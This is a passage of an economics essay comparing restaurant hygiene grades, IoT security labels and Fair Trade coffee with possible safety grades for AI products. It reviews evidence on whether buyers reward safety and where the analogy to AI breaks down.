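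*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) matched the inspections with sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Inspectors visited at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their first card served as a comparison group. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue didn't change when its hygiene score did. The table shows the effect of compulsory cards, with amounts for a restaurant with average revenue of $260,000 a year.

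| Grade | Change in revenue | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| A | +5.7% | +$14,800 |
| B | +0.7% | +$1,800 |
| C | −1.0% | −$2,600 |

If two-thirds of the $14,800 goes on food and staff, the restaurant has about $5,000 a year left to spend on staying clean. The reward seems to have come from extra diners rather than higher prices. Jin and Leslie had no prices for individual restaurants, but a price index for the Los Angeles area fell relative to other regions when the cards appeared. They suggest that the cards made it easier for diners to try somewhere new and so increased competition.

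The rewards depended on the letter grade, so they encouraged restaurants to reach a threshold and stop. Moving from 89 to 90 was worth about $13,000 a year to an average restaurant, but points above 90 added nothing. After the county introduced the cards, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90. Jin and Leslie think the more likely explanation is that inspectors overlooked a small violation to spare a restaurant a B, though some restaurants may have aimed for 90. Grades also rose over time, as they did with cars. The share of restaurants with an A went from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

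Some cities in the county let restaurants choose whether to display their grade cards. In those cities, an A raised revenue by only 3.3%, and restaurants with lower grades did not do significantly worse. A restaurant with a B could choose not to post its card, and diners may have thought that a restaurant with no card was still waiting for an inspection, because news reports had given the impression that posting was compulsory everywhere.

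### Did the grades make diners safer?

In the study's most famous result, Jin and Leslie found that compulsory grade cards cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by about 20%. Officials in many other places cited this finding when they introduced their own grades.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, conclude that the finding that hygiene grades reduced illness in Los Angeles doesn't hold up. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before grading began, so illness was already falling as the outbreak faded. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. After they corrected the comparison,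 the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defend the original conclusion in their reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, but concede that the fall in Los Angeles is large only when compared with central and northern California, and insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the cards may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but a regional outbreak explains the same pattern more simply.

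Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the revenue figures and say they have no evidence against them. The finding that a good grade raises revenue is therefore better supported than the finding that it prevents illness. Sellers can profit from a good score even if the label does little for the people it is supposed to protect, especially if inspectors are generous near the threshold.

Results from other fields are mixed. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which report cards for nursing homes led patients to better homes, but the effect was minimal. Another study they cite found that report cards for heart surgery left society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients, since a hospital can improve its record by avoiding the sickest people.

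*Digitizing Disclosure*, a later experiment with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by another 9%, and restaurants that had received one became less likely to get a second. Warnings like this are an effective penalty for the least safe sellers, but they give restaurants that are already clean no reason to become cleaner.

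### What people say they would pay for secure devices

Internet-connected cameras, speakers and routers are closer to AI products, because buyers can't see how secure they are and attackers keep looking for new weaknesses. Insecure devices can also harm people who don't own them. Criminals can take over thousands of badly protected cameras without the owners noticing and use them to overwhelm someone else's website.

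*What is security worth to consumers?* (Blythe, Johnson and Manning, 2020) asked 971 people in the UK how much more they would pay for a device that had 50% or 90% fewer security incidents.

| Device | Typical price | Average extra for better security | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi router | £40 | £25 | 63% |
| Security camera | £160 | £64 | 40% |
| Smart watch | £230 | £73 | 32% |
| Thermostat | £180 | £50 | 28% |
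| Smart TV | £500 | £69 | 14% |

These are hypothetical answers to an open-ended question, so they are probably too high. People offered a 90% reduction in risk didn't say they would pay significantly more than people offered 50%. The sample may have been too small to detect a difference, as Blythe and colleagues point out, or people may not have known how large the risk was to begin with. But if buyers pay for a "secure" device without caring much how secure it is, a maker will struggle to recover the cost of raising the reduction from 50% to 90%.

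In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues told participants that they would receive a discount coupon for a new $60 smart speaker or smoke detector, and that the coupon would depend on their answers. This gave participants a reason to answer honestly, though nobody bought anything because the device didn't exist. The researchers explained this afterwards and paid everyone $10 instead.

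In the first stage, 130 people valued one improvement at a time. They valued a password at about $13 over no access control, and automatic security updates at about $12 over none. They placed no value on adding a second proof of identity to the password. They agreed it was safer but didn't want the trouble of using it. A misuse filter that also refuses harmless requests could put customers off in much the same way.

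In the second stage, 50 people compared whole labels for the speaker. They would pay about $34 more for the most protective label than for no security information, and about $38 more for it than for the least protective label. People had valued the five improvements on the most protective label separately at a total of about $62, so the improvements were worth less together. A developer that adds up survey values for individual safeguards will overestimate what customers would pay for all of them.

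Participants also valued a device with no information about $23 more than one with a bad label. They assumed that the unlabelled device was roughly like the others on the market, as the people in Pfeuffer's experiment did with unlabelled AI products. These amounts are not quite consistent, because if moving from the worst label to none is worth $23 and from none to the best is worth $34, moving from worst to best should be worth $57, not $38. The price list stopped at $45, which may explain some of the difference, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

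Many people also misread the labels. In the first stage, 60% misunderstood "no access control". Nearly all of them thought it meant that the manufacturer had no control over the device, so they mistook a serious weakness for an advantage. If buyers can misread a label about passwords, a label about resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get an AI model to ignore its safeguards) would need very careful wording.

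### What people buy

Actual sales data for these devices are harder to obtain. Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2024), in *IoT Market Dynamics*, obtained almost five years of data from a leading Dutch online shop. They matched 385 cameras, printers, speakers and watches with security and privacy ratings from the country's main consumer association. After adjusting for price, overall quality and customer reviews, they found that a device rated 1.5 points higher on the ten-point security scale sold 56% more. The link weakened as prices rose.

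That reward would be much larger than the 11% for a car's safety award, but there are reasons to doubt it. Without the adjustments, security ratings and sales were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. One adjustment was for the number of reviews on the shop's own website, which mostly reflects how many people have bought the device (the correlation with sales was 0.80). Adjusting for something that sales produce can distort the result. Only about 5% of Dutch households belong to the consumer association, so most shoppers had probably never seen its ratings. Vetrivel and colleagues don't claim that security caused the sales.

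They also looked at a simple label stating how long a device will receive updates, which Dutch online shops have agreed to provide since 2020. Devices with complete information on the shop's page sold 69% more, though the same doubts about cause apply. The information was often missing or unreliable. Of 18 listings with complete details on both this shop and Amazon's Dutch site, none gave the same length of support on both.

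Singapore runs the best-known graded scheme. Level 1 requires basics such as unique default passwords and software updates, and Level 2 requires everything international standards make mandatory, according to the Cyber Security Agency's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme (CLS) For Consumers*. Level 3 adds secure design and an assessment of the software. The scheme is voluntary for most makers, but every home router must reach Level 1. By mid-February 2026, 870 products had earned a label, according to the digital ministry's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers (Factsheet)*.

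Nobody seems to have published how a higher label level affects prices or sales in Singapore. The government tracks the number of labelled products, whether products move up the levels and whether consumers know about the scheme, Cybersecurity Magazine reports. These measures show that makers take part, but not that customers pay more for labelled products. Makers can also benefit because one assessment can make it easier to sell in several countries. Finland, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the UK have agreed to recognise Singapore's labels or equivalent ones, according to the Chinese research institute CAICT.

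Singapore decided to raise its legal minimum for routers rather than wait for buyers to demand safer ones. In March 2026 the government announced that the minimum would rise to Level 2 by 2027, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore to mandate higher cybersecurity standards for residential routers by 2027* (2026). In February, CSA's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* already listed new Asus routers at Level 2 and a new TP-Link router at Level 1. Once the rule changes, Level 2 will no longer set Asus's routers apart. The change also protects people other than the router's owner, since attackers had infected more than 2,700 devices in Singapore as part of a worldwide network that could attack other systems.

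### Paying for the good of strangers

The Fair Trade label on coffee is a purer test of whether people will pay for someone else's benefit, because it promises better terms for farmers and does nothing for the drinker. In surveys, most people say they would pay extra for ethical products.

In *Consumer Demand for the Fair Trade Label*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015) tested this at a large American supermarket chain. They put either a Fair Trade label or a generic placebo label on the chain's two most popular bulk coffees and compared sales. At the same price, the Fair Trade label raised sales by almost 10%. They then raised the price of the labelled coffees.

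| Coffee | Price increase | Change in amount sold | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expensive | 8% | About none | About +8% |
| Cheaper | 9% | −30% | −24% |

Some shoppers do pay more to benefit strangers. Buyers of the more expensive certified coffee accepted an 8% premium, while many buyers of the cheaper one switched to uncertified coffee. Surveys in which most people promise to pay more don't reveal this difference, because shoppers who switch when the price rises may have given the same answer as those who don't.

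These results are more encouraging for third-party safety than the simple theory suggests. If AI customers behaved like these shoppers, a credible label for protecting outsiders could raise sales by nearly 10% at the same price, about as much as a car's safety award does. But the coffee tasted the same with either label, while a misuse filter can block a customer's work. A farmer's higher income may also be easier to picture than an attack that a filter makes slightly less likely. And many AI buyers are companies, whose purchasing managers would be spending their employer's money if they paid extra for strangers' safety.

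### Which of these conditions AI products meet

The labels with the best evidence behind them reached buyers when they were choosing. Los Angeles diners saw hygiene grade cards at the restaurant door, and cleaner kitchens earned nothing extra before the cards existed. AI developers' price lists show no independent safety grade. A purchasing manager can look one up, but a traveller using a travel agency's chatbot doesn't know which model is answering. Marketplaces that list hundreds of models could inform some buyers by showing a safety score beside each price, much as Yelp showed hygiene scores for restaurants.

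Buyers also need a grader they can trust. Car makers don't pay the insurers' institute for their awards, and the insurers that fund it save money when cars are safer. County inspectors in Los Angeles didn't work for the restaurants either, yet they seem to have rounded scores of 89 up to 90. AI auditors will be more tempted to grade leniently if developers pay them, as will probably happen under the Illinois law, so somebody would need to check the auditors' work.

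How easily a product can stand out depends less on the number of grades than on where most products fall. No developer is near the top of the AI Safety Index, so an equally strict scale for products would probably leave plenty of room for safer products to score higher than the rest.

AI safeguards differ most in whether they protect the buyer. An agent that makes fewer wrong payments protects its buyer, as a clean kitchen protects a diner, so a label could reasonably be expected to earn something for it. A filter on pathogen questions mainly protects other people, so at best it resembles Fair Trade coffee. If it blocks legitimate work, it also resembles the second login step that nobody would pay for.

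### Where the comparison fails

A car's frame doesn't change between the crash test and a crash, but AI products change much faster than the labels in these markets allow for. Los Angeles inspected each restaurant about twice a year, and new Singapore labels last three years. A grade that Fable earned in June 2026 would have been out of date by July, when Anthropic changed its filters. Like an insurer's assessment, an AI label would have to lapse whenever the version or settings changed, so it would be more expensive to maintain.

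AI tests also go out of date because attackers study models to find their weakest points, a problem crash tests don't have. A safeguard that blocked 99% of last spring's tricks may fail against this autumn's. Publishing the test helps developers prepare for it, as car makers do for the 35-mile-an-hour crash, and training a model on test questions costs much less than redesigning a car. Annual revisions have kept the insurers' award useful, but an AI grader would have to revise its tests every few months and keep many of them secret, so buyers would have to take more on trust.

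The largest difference between these markets and AI is who gets hurt. Car crashes and food poisoning mostly hurt customers, and they happen often enough to count. Even so, researchers still disagree about whether restaurant grades prevented any illness. The worst AI accidents would mostly hurt people who aren't customers, and could be too rare for anyone to compare developers by their accident records.

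A single grade like Euro NCAP's car safety rating can make buyers reward protection they wouldn't pay for separately. Suppose a top grade would bring an AI developer $10 million a year in extra profit before safety costs. The work that protects buyers costs $4 million, and a misuse safeguard costs $3 million, including business lost from customers it drives away. If the grade requires only buyer protection, the developer skips the safeguard and keeps $6 million. If the grade requires both, the developer does both, because it still makes $3 million more than it would without the grade.

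If the safeguard costs $7 million instead, the developer gives up the grade, as some car brands give up the fifth star. It may then drop the buyer protection too, since customers can no longer see it. A grader would have to keep the third-party requirement cheap enough for developers to want the grade, and the most expensive safeguards, such as a long delay before release, may never be cheap enough to include.
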